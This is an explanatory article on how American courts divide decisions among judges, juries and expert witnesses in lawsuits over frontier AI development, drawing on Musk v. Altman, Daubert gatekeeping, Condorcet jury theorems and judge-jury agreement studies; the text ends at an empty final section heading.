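# Courts and juries as decision makers on frontier AI development

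## How courts divide decisions between judges, juries and experts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, people who object to how companies develop these models have begun to sue. They have asked courts to decide whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, kept its charitable purpose, whether a chatbot's design was negligent (meaning that its maker failed to take reasonable care), and whether development of the most advanced models should stop. The people who decide these questions are jurors, who are members of the public serving for a single trial, and generalist judges, who hear all kinds of cases and need no technical training in their subjects.

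Courts have this role partly by default. At a Federal Bar Association discussion in California, the new chief judge of the federal trial court for the state's northern district asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts "to figure out how we're going to do this", according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

Researchers have studied for decades how well jurors and generalist judges handle technical disputes. Their findings depend a good deal on the task studied, because American courts assign different parts of a dispute to different people.

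### One lawsuit from complaint to appeal

Suppose a woman follows a chatbot's medical advice and ends up in hospital. She wants money from the developer and a court order making it change the model. She becomes the plaintiff by filing a complaint, which sets out her claim and the relief she seeks. Federal courts can hear it only on certain grounds, which the U.S. Courts guide to civil suits lists. Her case qualifies because she and the developer come from different states and have more than $75,000 at stake. Without such a ground, she would sue in a state court, where the procedure is usually similar.

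The developer has 21 days to answer, and may first ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge alone decides this motion, taking the alleged facts as true and asking whether they amount to a plausible claim that the law recognises. No standard of proof applies yet, because nobody has offered any proof. The plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a real connection to the matter and a harm of her own from it. A woman with a hospital bill has standing, but someone who sues over a catastrophe that has not happened will find it much harder to show.

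If the case survives, discovery follows. The two sides hand over documents and question each other's witnesses under oath, mostly out of public view, and the judge settles disputes over who must disclose what. An outsider's lawyers might obtain a laboratory's internal safety tests this way. But under Rule 45 of the federal rules, reprinted in *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2025), a judge may cancel or narrow a subpoena (a formal demand for evidence) that would expose a trade secret or confidential research. The judge may also protect an expert whom neither side hired from having to disclose opinions and studies. In both situations the judge can still order disclosure if the party asking shows a substantial need and ensures reasonable compensation.

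Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it if no dispute of fact needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. In deciding this, the judge considers whether a reasonable jury could find for the party opposing the request, and may not choose between witnesses based on who is more convincing.

The vast majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement whose terms often stay secret. Jury trials resolved 5.5% of civil cases in 1962 and less than 1% in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Right to a Jury Trial in Civil Cases Part 3*. Research on jurors therefore concerns the people who decide a small fraction of suits, although lawyers presumably consider what a jury would do when they settle.

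If the chatbot case reaches trial, either side can insist on a jury for the money claim. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, and their verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. The judge decides what evidence the jurors may hear and explains the law to them, and the jurors decide who is responsible and how much the defendant owes. If both sides give up the jury, the judge does all of this alone in a bench trial.

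The plaintiff must prove her case by a "preponderance of the evidence", which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* defines as more likely than not. Criminal juries use the much stricter test of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a few civil matters, such as a claim that a patent is invalid, require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence". Under the civil test, even when the science is uncertain, jurors who think it 55% likely that the chatbot's design caused the injury should find for the plaintiff, and she ordinarily recovers all of her damages, not 55% of them.

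The judge can ask the jury for just a verdict or for written answers to specific questions, and the order of the questions affects which ones the jury considers. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission, the jurors found that he had sued too late, so they never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided any wrongdoing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

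A judge keeps some control after a verdict. If no reasonable jury could have reached the same verdict on the evidence, the judge can enter judgment for the other side. The judge can also order a new trial if the verdict goes against the evidence, or let the plaintiff avoid a new trial by accepting lower damages.

The loser may appeal. Appeal judges hear no witnesses. They decide questions of law afresh but mostly defer on facts. The Seventh Amendment to the Constitution bars federal courts from re-examining a fact that a jury has tried, except by the methods of the common law, and appeal judges accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless those findings are clearly wrong.

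### Law and fact, damages and injunctions

Judges generally decide questions of law and juries decide questions of fact. In negligence cases, "fact" includes whether a firm behaved reasonably, which the Supreme Court leaves to the jury even though it looks like a judgement about standards. The *Seventh Amendment* section (2022) of the Constitution Annotated, the official commentary on the Constitution, describes a 1968 case in which the Court reversed an appeal court that had itself ruled that a dock-loading company acted unreasonably towards an injured worker. In the chatbot suit, then, the jury would ordinarily decide how much testing a careful developer does before releasing a model.

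Other technical questions have gone to judges. In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996) the Court held that judges alone interpret the wording of patents, partly because it thought they were better placed than juries to do so. Relative competence therefore already has some influence on who decides, at least where history gives no clear answer. Judges may also tell jurors what they think of the evidence, provided the jurors have the final say on the facts. But in 1933 the Court held that a trial judge had gone too far by telling jurors that a witness who wipes his hands while testifying is almost always lying.

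Whether a plaintiff gets a jury depends as much on the remedy she wants as on the wrong she alleges. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trial in "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars, and judges apply it by looking to England in 1791, where courts of law awarded damages with juries and separate courts of equity gave other remedies with a judge sitting alone. The federal rules merged the two systems in 1938, but the old division still determines who gets a jury. Judges traditionally decide equitable claims without one. These are claims for remedies such as the return of gains or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Where Congress creates a new right and lets people sue for damages over it, they can generally have a jury too.

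Many suits combine legal and equitable claims. The Supreme Court held in *Beacon Theatres v. Westover* (1959) and *Dairy Queen v. Wood* (1962) that the jury normally goes first, so that a judge's findings on the equitable claim cannot pre-empt it. The injured chatbot user would therefore put her damages claim to a jury, and the judge would then decide whether to order changes to the model, accepting the facts the jury had found. If she wanted an order before trial, she would ask the judge for a preliminary injunction. She would have to show that she will probably win and that she faces harm money cannot later repair, and the judge would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

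The historical test can be hard to apply to claims that nobody could have brought in 1791. *Equity, Law, and the Seventh Amendment*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, proposes presuming a jury right, with exceptions for areas of law, remedies and procedures for combining cases that developed in equity. The article argues that judges could then decide more predictably and accurately who gets a jury.

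A judge deciding an equitable claim can seek an advisory jury's verdict and then adopt or reject it. U.S. Code's *Rule 39* allows this for any issue in a case with no right to a jury, and the parties may instead agree to make the jury's verdict binding. In *Musk v. Altman*, the prominent AI example, nine advisory jurors took less than two hours in May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

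### Expert witnesses and the judge as gatekeeper

The judge and jurors in the chatbot case would need to understand how developers train and test models. Expert witnesses, whom a court allows to give opinions because of their specialised knowledge, can explain this. In the United States, one side usually hires and pays each expert. Because each side chooses experts who help its case, the judge decides, before or during trial, whether an expert's opinion is reliable enough for the jury to hear. This is called gatekeeping.

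Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that decision. Under the present text, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness can qualify through experience as well as through formal study. The side that calls the expert must then show the judge that each of the following is more likely than not true:

- the expert's knowledge will help whoever decides the facts;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
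- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

This text reflects three Supreme Court decisions. In *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals Inc* (1993), a case about an anti-nausea drug and birth defects, the Court held that "general acceptance" among scientists, the older *Frye* test, was no longer the sole standard, and made trial judges responsible for assessing reliability themselves. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) it held that a judge may reject an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, and that appeal courts should overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) it extended the judge's duty from scientists to all experts, in that case a tyre-failure analyst. Some states, including New York, still use the *Frye* test.

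The justices in *Daubert* also gave judges five factors to consider, none of them decisive: whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, whether standards control how it is used, and whether other scientists accept it. Forecasts about advanced AI do poorly on these factors, because predictions about systems that do not exist cannot yet be tested and have no known error rate. Judges have latitude, however, and long experience in a field can be enough. In *Musk v. Altman*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell to testify that AI carries substantial risks, but excluded his opinion that those risks could become catastrophic to the extent that it relied on other people's estimates of the probability of extinction.

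*Daubert* requires judges to understand the science well enough to assess it. Under *Frye*, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, a judge could more or less count how many scientists accepted a method. Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained in dissent that the *Daubert* majority was asking judges to become "amateur scientists".

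The words "more likely than not" entered Rule 702 only in December 2023. The committee that drafts the rules thought this had been the standard all along, but many courts had been leaving doubts about an expert's data or use of a method to the jury. They treated these doubts as questions of weight (how much to believe the opinion) rather than admissibility (whether the jury should hear it at all), which the committee called incorrect. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, traces part of the confusion to *Daubert*. Strict judges could quote that decision's gatekeeping duty, while lenient ones could quote its advice that cross-examination is the proper answer to "shaky but admissible" evidence.

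The committee also reworded the last requirement, so that judges ask whether the expert's opinion goes further than the method allows. An earlier draft had banned overstatement outright, and some members feared endless disputes over single words such as "definitely". The committee reasoned in its note that jurors may lack the knowledge to tell when an expert has overstated a conclusion. Much of the case for strict gatekeeping depends on this factual claim about jurors.

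The party calling an expert must show the judge that the opinion is reliable but need not show that it is correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify. An expert who has not read every relevant study may also testify, and the other side can raise the omission in cross-examination. Because AI risk is so unsettled, jurors would often still hear two qualified experts who disagree. If the judge excludes the only expert on a point that the plaintiff must prove, however, the case may end without a trial. The families in *Daubert* lost this way. After the Supreme Court sent their case back, the appeals court found their experts' testimony inadmissible and upheld summary judgment for the drug company.

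### Who would decide the AI questions now in court

The table below shows how federal courts ordinarily divide these decisions. The Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury trial does not bind state courts, but most state constitutions include a similar right. The entries for copyright, antitrust and penalties are based on Supreme Court cases collected in the Constitution Annotated. In every row, the judge also rules on motions to dismiss, summary judgment and which experts may testify.

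| Question | What a jury decides | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Did a company abandon its charitable purpose? | Nothing binding if the plaintiff seeks only equitable remedies; an advisory verdict is possible | Liability, and any return of gains or change to the company |
| Did a chatbot's design injure a user? | Whether the developer was negligent, whether that caused the injury, and damages | Any order to change the product |
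| Should development stop? | Nothing binding; an advisory verdict is possible | Whether to grant an injunction |
| Did AI companies break antitrust law? | Liability and damages, where the plaintiff seeks damages | Any injunction |
| Did training a model infringe copyright? | Infringement, damages and disputed facts behind a fair-use defence | Whether those facts amount to fair use (lawful copying without permission); any injunction |
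| Was government action against a developer lawful? | Usually nothing if the developer sues the federal government; liability if the government sues for civil penalties | The legality of the government's action; the size of any penalty, where Congress leaves that to the judge |

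## Arguments about whether non-experts can decide technical disputes

Long before the lawsuits over frontier AI, mathematicians, philosophers and judges argued about whether non-experts can answer technical questions well. They reasoned mostly from principle, with little data, and some of their disagreements depend on facts that researchers could check.

### Whether nine jurors do better than one

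The best-known argument in favour of juries is a mathematical one that the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It also assumes that each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the votes are independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that, under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a huge group is almost certain to be right.

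If each of nine jurors is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine, multiplied by *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>9−k</sup>. For *p* = 0.6, the chances of five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are 25.1%, 25.1%, 16.1%, 6.0% and 1.0%. A majority of at least five is therefore right about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for one juror. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than one juror or a coin toss.

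A larger majority is also more likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority winning by *d* votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>d</sup>). If each juror has a 60% chance of being right (*p* = 0.6), a five-to-four majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single juror, while a unanimous nine are right 97% of the time. The 97% applies only if the nine reached the same answer separately. Jurors become unanimous by talking until the minority gives way, so the figure is not a good argument for the unanimity that federal civil juries normally need.

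Independence is the weak premise, because all the jurors hear the same witnesses. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that a growing jury then approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. To see the effect on nine jurors, suppose that the expert testimony points to the truth in 70% of trials and away from it in 30%, and that each juror reads it the way it points three times out of four. One juror is still right 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), but adding more jurors now helps much less:

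| | One juror | Nine jurors | 99 jurors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent jurors | 60% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Jurors who rely on the same experts | 60% | 68% | 70% | 70% |

Jurors may also copy one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each juror has some chance of adopting an opinion leader's vote and otherwise judges alone. When the leader is wrong, a juror gets the right answer only by not copying and then judging correctly. If that happens less than half the time, a large jury will reach the wrong verdict too. If jurors who judge alone are right 60% of the time, a chance of copying above one in six is enough to cause this, and the large jury is then no more reliable than its leader. The leader could be a forceful foreman or, in a technical trial, a persuasive expert. But *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits the economist Krishna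 Ladha with showing that correlation between votes can make a majority more accurate when different groups of voters tend to make opposite mistakes, which is an argument for mixed juries.

Dietrich and Spiekermann preserve part of the theorem by weakening Condorcet's other premise. They allow for cases in which the evidence misleads most people, and assume only that favourable cases are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. Under this assumption, larger groups still do better, though they never become infallible, and discussion helps because jurors who pool what they noticed become more competent.

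None of this shows that jurors in a technical trial are right more than half the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns against relying on the theorem without specific evidence that the voters are competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that people who knew they were usually wrong could simply reverse their answers. But jurors serve for one trial and seldom find out whether they were right. To test jurors' competence, researchers would have to give them cases with a known answer, record each person's view before discussion, and measure how often jurors make the same mistake. They could do this for the question of whether a chatbot's advice caused an injury. It is much harder to do for the question of whether a developer behaved reasonably, because that is partly a question of values and people dispute whether it has a correct answer.

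### Choosing between experts who disagree

To do better than chance, a juror must be able to tell the better expert from the worse one. Scott Brewer argued in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998) that most jurors and judges cannot. He imagined twelve people with no mathematical training listening to two groups of mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and then deciding who is right. Brewer thought this was plainly a poor way to find the truth, and that American courts do something disturbingly similar.

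Brewer argued that non-experts cannot assess a scientific claim for themselves, so they have to defer to an expert. In a lawsuit the experts contradict each other, so the non-experts must also choose whom to defer to. They cannot choose on the scientific merits, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. Brewer held that a choice made this way is "epistemically arbitrary" (it gives no good reason to think the chosen expert is right) unless the person choosing understands the aims and methods of science. In his view most judges and jurors do not, so their choice of expert is arbitrary, and the verdict that depends on it is often unjustified by the law's own standards. He called the value that such verdicts violate "intellectual due process".

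The judge's screening of expert witnesses makes it harder, in one respect, for jurors to choose between them. Credentials help jurors tell a scientist from a charlatan, but once the judge has excluded the charlatans, jurors may be left with two professors whose careers are equally impressive.

One reply is that people often choose sensibly between experts without mastering their subjects. A juror can ask who is paying each witness, whether one of them avoided the other's strongest criticism, how their earlier predictions turned out, and what other specialists think. Condorcet's theorem requires only that jurors be right somewhat more often than wrong, and cues like these might be enough for that. Brewer could still object that a juror does not know which cues to trust. Jurors also don't see some of the best cues at trial. If 95 out of 100 specialists agree with one side, the jury may still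 see one witness for each side. The dispute is then partly about whether a verdict needs a method that usually gives the right answer or reasons that the jurors themselves could defend.

Another reply is that non-experts can learn. Erica Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, agreed that litigants were poorly served, but blamed judges' habits. She argued that many judges skipped the scientific part of gatekeeping and used rules of convenience, so they excluded uncontroversial science and admitted claims with no scientific basis. She offered her article as a primer, which assumes judges can improve. Learning is more promising for judges, who hear many experts over a career, than for jurors, who may hear only two.

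Experiments can test Brewer's claim by varying the quality of an expert's evidence separately from the expert's credentials. If verdicts follow the quality of the evidence, Brewer was too pessimistic about jurors.

### Whether a case can be too complex for a jury

Brewer doubted judges as well as jurors. In the 1970s, however, many of the defendants who complained about juries wanted a judge to decide instead. They relied on a Supreme Court footnote in *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970), a suit that shareholders brought on behalf of an investment company. The footnote listed three factors for deciding whether an issue is "legal", and so a matter for a jury. These were historical custom, the remedy, and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". The Court did not apply the third factor in *Ross*, and none of its earlier decisions had used it.

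Several federal trial judges nevertheless relied on it to take complicated cases away from juries. One such case was an antitrust suit against IBM, in which the jury failed to agree after a five-month trial. When the judge asked the foreman whether a jury should hear such a case, he said it would need jurors who were computer technicians, lawyers and economists all at once.

Appeal courts then split. In *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979), the Ninth Circuit heard suits by investors in a collapsed property company. The trial judge, expecting a two-year trial, had struck out the jury on his own initiative, and the appeal judges restored it. They doubted that the Supreme Court would abandon almost two hundred years of historical tests in a footnote. They also rejected the idea that a judge would do better, reasoning that lawyers have to teach the subject to whoever decides and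 that judges generally know no more about computers or economics than the average juror. Finally, they saw no way to separate cases too complex for a jury from the rest, since tax disputes and air crashes can be as complicated as securities fraud.

The judges admitted there was little research on jurors' abilities, and attributed this partly to the secrecy of the jury room. The one major study to breach that secrecy had led to a public rebuke from the Attorney General and a congressional investigation. Both the judges' confidence in juries and their critics' doubts were therefore largely assumptions.

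A year later, the Third Circuit's *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980) reached the opposite conclusion. American television makers had accused Japanese rivals of a conspiracy lasting at least thirty years and involving almost a hundred firms. Nine years of discovery had produced millions of documents, and the trial judge, Edward Becker of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, expected the trial to last a year. In *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Matsushita Elec. Indus. Co.* (1979), he had kept the jury because he believed that jurors together are at least as perceptive as one judge.

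On appeal the defendants offered historical precedents, including a 1603 report in which an English judge declined to leave old deeds to "a jury of ploughmen". The Third Circuit found this history too thin. It accepted a different argument, based on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, or fair procedure. A jury that cannot understand the evidence cannot protect anyone against a mistaken decision, the majority reasoned, so in such a case due process outweighs the right to a jury. To identify these cases, a trial judge should look at:

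- the size of the suit, including the length of the trial and the amount of evidence;
- how difficult the concepts are, which the amount of expert testimony may indicate;
- how hard it is to separate the issues from one another.

The judge must first try to simplify or divide the case, and may remove the jury only in exceptional circumstances. The Third Circuit sent the television suit back for Becker to apply this test.

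The majority gave several reasons to presume that a judge can cope, without claiming that judges are cleverer than jurors. They argued that a long trial disrupts a judge's life less, and that judges are used to sorting evidence, must explain their findings in writing, and can reopen a trial if they are confused. They added that a judge has to understand the case anyway to rule on motions. This last point is strong, but it shows only that the judge must follow the evidence well enough to know whether a reasonable jury could go either way, which is easier than finding the right answer.

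Judge John Gibbons dissented. He blamed the complexity mostly on the decision to combine so many claims, and would have split them among separate juries, however inefficient that might be. He also feared that judges' unspoken sympathies would influence which cases they found too complex for a jury. And he valued the jury as "a sort of ad hoc parliament" that makes the public more willing to accept a court's authority. This last argument depends on whether people accept jury verdicts more readily, which researchers could ask them, so proof that judges are more accurate would not refute it.

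The exception has had little practical effect. In *Roger Cotten v. Witco Chemical*, a later appeal court questioned whether it existed and held that even a case "most difficult, if not impossible" for a jury would not qualify. *Juries in Complex Intellectual Property Cases* (1994) reports that the argument had spread to patent and technology suits. Two years later, in *Markman*, the Supreme Court assigned the interpretation of all patents, simple or difficult, to judges, but it did not let them remove a jury whenever a case looked hard. Several leading AI companies are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A developer facing a damages claim in a federal court there could not avoid a jury by arguing that neural networks are too complicated.

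The two appeal courts disagreed about whether judges outperform juries as cases get harder. Researchers could test this by asking judges and juries to decide the same cases and grading the cases' difficulty by the Third Circuit's three factors. Some of the cases would need known answers, since a judge and jury who agree may both be wrong.

### Bazelon and Leventhal on how much science judges should study

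A judge who reviews a government agency's decision has an easier task than one who must find the facts, because the agency has already weighed the science. But in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, two judges on the federal appeals court in Washington still disagreed about how much of the science they should try to understand. The case concerned rules to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed them if the emissions "will endanger" public health, and the industry argued that the evidence fell short of that standard. A panel of three judges agreed with the industry, but in March 1975 the court set that ruling aside so that the full court could hear the case (*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, 1975). In 1976 the full court upheld the rules by five votes to four.

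In his majority opinion, Judge Skelly Wright reviewed the research study by study. In one, women living within four metres of a major road had about a third more lead in their blood than women living farther away. The industry pointed to a second neighbourhood where distance made no difference, and Wright answered that nobody there lived close enough to the road for a difference to appear. The dissenters reviewed the same record and found the case against petrol lead speculative.

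Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with the majority but thought it "dangerously unreliable" for judges without technical training to review scientific evidence. He argued that they would do more good by making agencies disclose their evidence and explain their reasoning, so that scientists and the public could find the mistakes. He accepted that a court might sometimes find a technical decision irrational, but thought judges should be more reluctant to do so the less they understood the evidence.

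Judge Harold Leventhal also voted to uphold the rules. He replied that Congress had given agencies broad powers because courts would check how they used them, and that judges cannot check a decision they do not understand. Review without understanding would be a "charade" and worse than no review. Judges needed enough background to follow the argument, he said, but did not need to become experts. If that proved too much, Congress could create specialised courts.

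Leventhal suspected, with some reason, that the gap between them was small if Bazelon accepted any review of substance at all. They differed mainly over how hard a judge should look, and the five-to-four vote does not settle that. The judges disagreed partly about how much proof the words "will endanger" required, which is a question of law, so the split may not show that judges still disagree about the science after studying it carefully, as Bazelon would expect.

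The dispute between Bazelon and Leventhal would bear directly on a challenge to a government rule on AI. In a private suit there is often no agency decision to review, and a judge considering an injunction has to find the facts. Leventhal noted that such judges had always had to learn the subject. *Daubert* later required something similar of judges who assess expert evidence. Bazelon's focus on procedure could still help in a negligence case. Jurors may find it easier to judge whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, kept records and responded to its staff's warnings than whether the model was safe. But a developer could follow good procedures and still release a dangerous product.

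Researchers could test Leventhal's position by comparing judges' scientific rulings with specialists' later conclusions, to see whether judges who had studied the field came closer. They could test Bazelon's by following agency decisions that courts sent back for better procedure, to see whether the new decisions were better.

### Problems in which one decision shifts many others

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, raised a difficulty that better-informed judges and jurors would not remove. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), which he first circulated among colleagues in 1957, he argued that courts differ from other ways of making decisions because the people affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments to whoever decides. He considered a problem unsuitable for a court if its nature makes that participation meaningless.

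Fuller used the word polycentric, or many-centred, for problems in which each decision affects the others. One of his examples is a woman who left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so neither side can argue for any single painting without knowing where the others will go. Setting wages and prices in court would be harder still. A rise in the price of aluminium affects steel, plastics and wood, and those changes have further effects. Fuller compared this to pulling one strand of a spider's web, which shifts the tension everywhere. Many people would be affected, and a three-cent rise would affect different people from a four-cent rise, so the court could not know whom to hear until it had decided.

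A court would probably struggle to judge the effects of an order to stop training the most advanced AI models. Those effects would depend on which companies the order covered, how long it lasted, and how competitors, customers and foreign governments responded, and most of these parties would not be in the courtroom. Fuller warned that ordinary cases can conceal the same difficulty, and a claim for damages by one injured user could be such a case. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If its other crossings are similar, the railway may have to build underpasses along the whole line, and accidents during construction could kill more people than the underpasses save. In the same way, a verdict that a chatbot needed a particular safety test could become a rule for products the jury never considered.

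Courts nevertheless handle many polycentric disputes. In bankruptcy, for example, judges supervise the division of assets among creditors, and whatever one creditor gets, the others lose. Judges considering an injunction must weigh the public interest, and outsiders can sometimes submit their views, as IBM did in the Japanese television case. Fuller regarded polycentricity as a matter of degree, and thought courts could absorb some of it by adjusting their precedents as new cases revealed unexpected effects. That takes years, however, and suits a slowly changing industry better than AI. For strongly polycentric problems, Fuller thought the only suitable methods were agreement between the parties and direction by a manager. Bankruptcy gives him some support, because creditors negotiate much of the outcome among themselves. In AI policy, the nearest equivalent to a manager would be a regulator,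 which raises the question of how liability compares with regulation.

Past court orders that reorganised whole companies or public institutions would be the best test of Fuller's argument. Researchers could count how often judges had to rewrite these orders because of effects on people the court had never heard. If judges seldom had to, or did so quickly, the limit Fuller described would be less severe than he supposed.

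## How often judges and juries agree on the same case

Comparing bench trials with jury trials is a poor way to find out whether judges or juries decide better, because litigants choose who hears their case, so judges and juries get different cases. In state courts in 2005, plaintiffs won 51% of the tort cases (claims for injury or other harm) that juries decided and 56% of those that judges decided. Diamond and Salerno point out in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* that the difference in cases can make both the similarities and the differences in verdicts misleading.

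In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, of the Chicago Jury Project, compared how judges and juries decided the same cases. While each jury was still deliberating, they asked the trial judge to fill in a questionnaire saying how he or she would have decided without a jury. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 criminal trials before 555 judges. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them.

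The method has two weaknesses. The judge's verdict was hypothetical, so it had no consequences for the defendant. Kalven and Zeisel also never checked that the judges had answered before hearing the jury's verdict, and a judge who already knew it may have leaned towards it.

*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Once the jury retired, court staff gave the judge a questionnaire with separate parts to complete before and after the verdict. Between the two studies, the psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod (1994) collected questionnaires from judges and jurors in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials, as part of an experiment on letting jurors take notes and question witnesses. The encyclopedia article *Jury* gives their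 results for the criminal trials.

| Criminal trials | Number of trials | Judge and jury agreed | Only the judge would have convicted | Only the jury convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalven and Zeisel | 3,576 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Heuer and Penrod | 85 | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| Eisenberg and colleagues | 318 | 75% | 19% | 6% |

The first and last rows count hung juries as half convictions and half acquittals. The difference between 78% and 75% is small enough to be chance, although American juries had become much more representative of the public over the half-century between them. But agreement varied widely by place, from 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Prosecutors and defence lawyers in each place may have sent different kinds of case to trial, so the juries themselves may not have differed that much.

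### Which side is stricter

In all three studies, most disagreements were cases in which the judge would have convicted and the jury acquitted. Kalven and Zeisel thought this happened because juries demanded more proof, weighed some evidence differently, sympathised with some defendants and disliked some laws. They did not think jurors had misunderstood the evidence. They suggested that close cases "liberated" jurors to follow their own values, an idea that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) revisited.

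Critics objected that Kalven and Zeisel knew what jurors thought only through the judges. Eisenberg and colleagues also had the jurors' own ratings of the evidence, on a scale from 1 (weak) to 7 (strong). In the cases that jurors rated near the middle of the scale, judges would have convicted 37 defendants whom the jury acquitted, while juries convicted only 10 whom the judge would have acquitted. Judges would have convicted in about 65% of the cases they rated 4. Juries convicted in about half of those cases, and in nearly 80% once the judge's rating reached 5. Judges and juries therefore seem to have read the evidence in much the same way, but juries needed stronger evidence to convict. However, judges who thought the evidence weak acquitted more often than juries did, and juries in Phoenix were slightly stricter than judges, though that difference could be due to chance.

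If the standard of proof explains most of the gap, the gap should shrink in civil cases, where the standard is lower, and it does. Judges in the Chicago project's civil trials agreed with 79% of verdicts, according to a review of Neil Vidmar's book *Medical Malpractice & The American Jury*. The jury alone favoured the plaintiff in 11% of cases, and the judge alone did so in 10%. Private suits against AI developers are civil, so these figures are a better guide to them than the criminal ones, and they don't support the idea that juries favour plaintiffs more than judges do.

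In 125 civil trials studied by the jury researcher Valerie Hans, juries agreed with the judge slightly more often when the defendant was a business than when it was an individual. Diamond and Salerno report that when the judge thought the evidence favoured the defendant, juries agreed in 69% of cases against businesses and 60% of cases against individuals. When the judge thought it favoured the plaintiff, juries agreed in 88% and 81%. A developer worried that jurors dislike large companies could take this as a sign that jurors treat companies fairly, but it could also mean that judges share whatever higher expectations jurors have of companies. Juries also still found against the business in about three in ten of the cases where the judge thought the evidence favoured it.

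Newer evidence comes from South Korea, where the judge's verdict actually decides the case. The country introduced juries in criminal trials in 2008 (Library of Congress, 2022), but their verdicts do not bind the judge. In 160 cases from 2008 to 2022 in which judge and jury disagreed, judges commonly convicted defendants the jury would have acquitted, whatever the crime. However, Korean judges know the jury's verdict before they rule and take some part in the deliberations, so their agreement with the jury is weaker evidence than a verdict written down in private. The same limitation applies to American advisory juries. In *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jurors after they had given their answer, so her agreement does not show what she would have decided without them.

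### Whether hard cases widen the gap

The Third Circuit feared that some cases are too complicated for a jury and presumed that a judge could handle them. If that were right, judges and juries should disagree more often as cases get harder. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed virtually as often in difficult cases as in the rest. But *Jury Research in America* points out that the judges in the study had rated almost all the cases easy to understand.

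Heuer and Penrod set out to study complexity, and included civil trials. According to Diamond and Salerno, they also found no sign that complexity made judges and juries disagree more. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges and jurors separately how complex the evidence was, and jurors found the same trials harder than judges did. The table gives the agreement rate at each level of complexity, with the number of trials in brackets.

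| Who rated the evidence | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 76% (172) | 81% (104) | 54% (13) |
| Jurors | 84% (45) | 75% (214) | 81% (16) |

The 54% is the only result that suggests the Third Circuit was right, and it comes from seven agreements in 13 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. Legal complexity made little difference either. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials that judges thought legally simple and in 72% of those they thought legally complex.

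Across the ordinary range of cases, judges and juries do not seem to disagree more often when a case is harder. But the Third Circuit was writing about extremely difficult cases, which these studies barely cover. A felony trial that a judge rates 6 out of 7 for difficulty is probably still much simpler than the Japanese television case or a dispute between computer scientists over how a model will behave. Judges and juries might also keep agreeing in hard cases because neither can follow the evidence and both side with the more persuasive expert.

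### When judge and jury are both wrong

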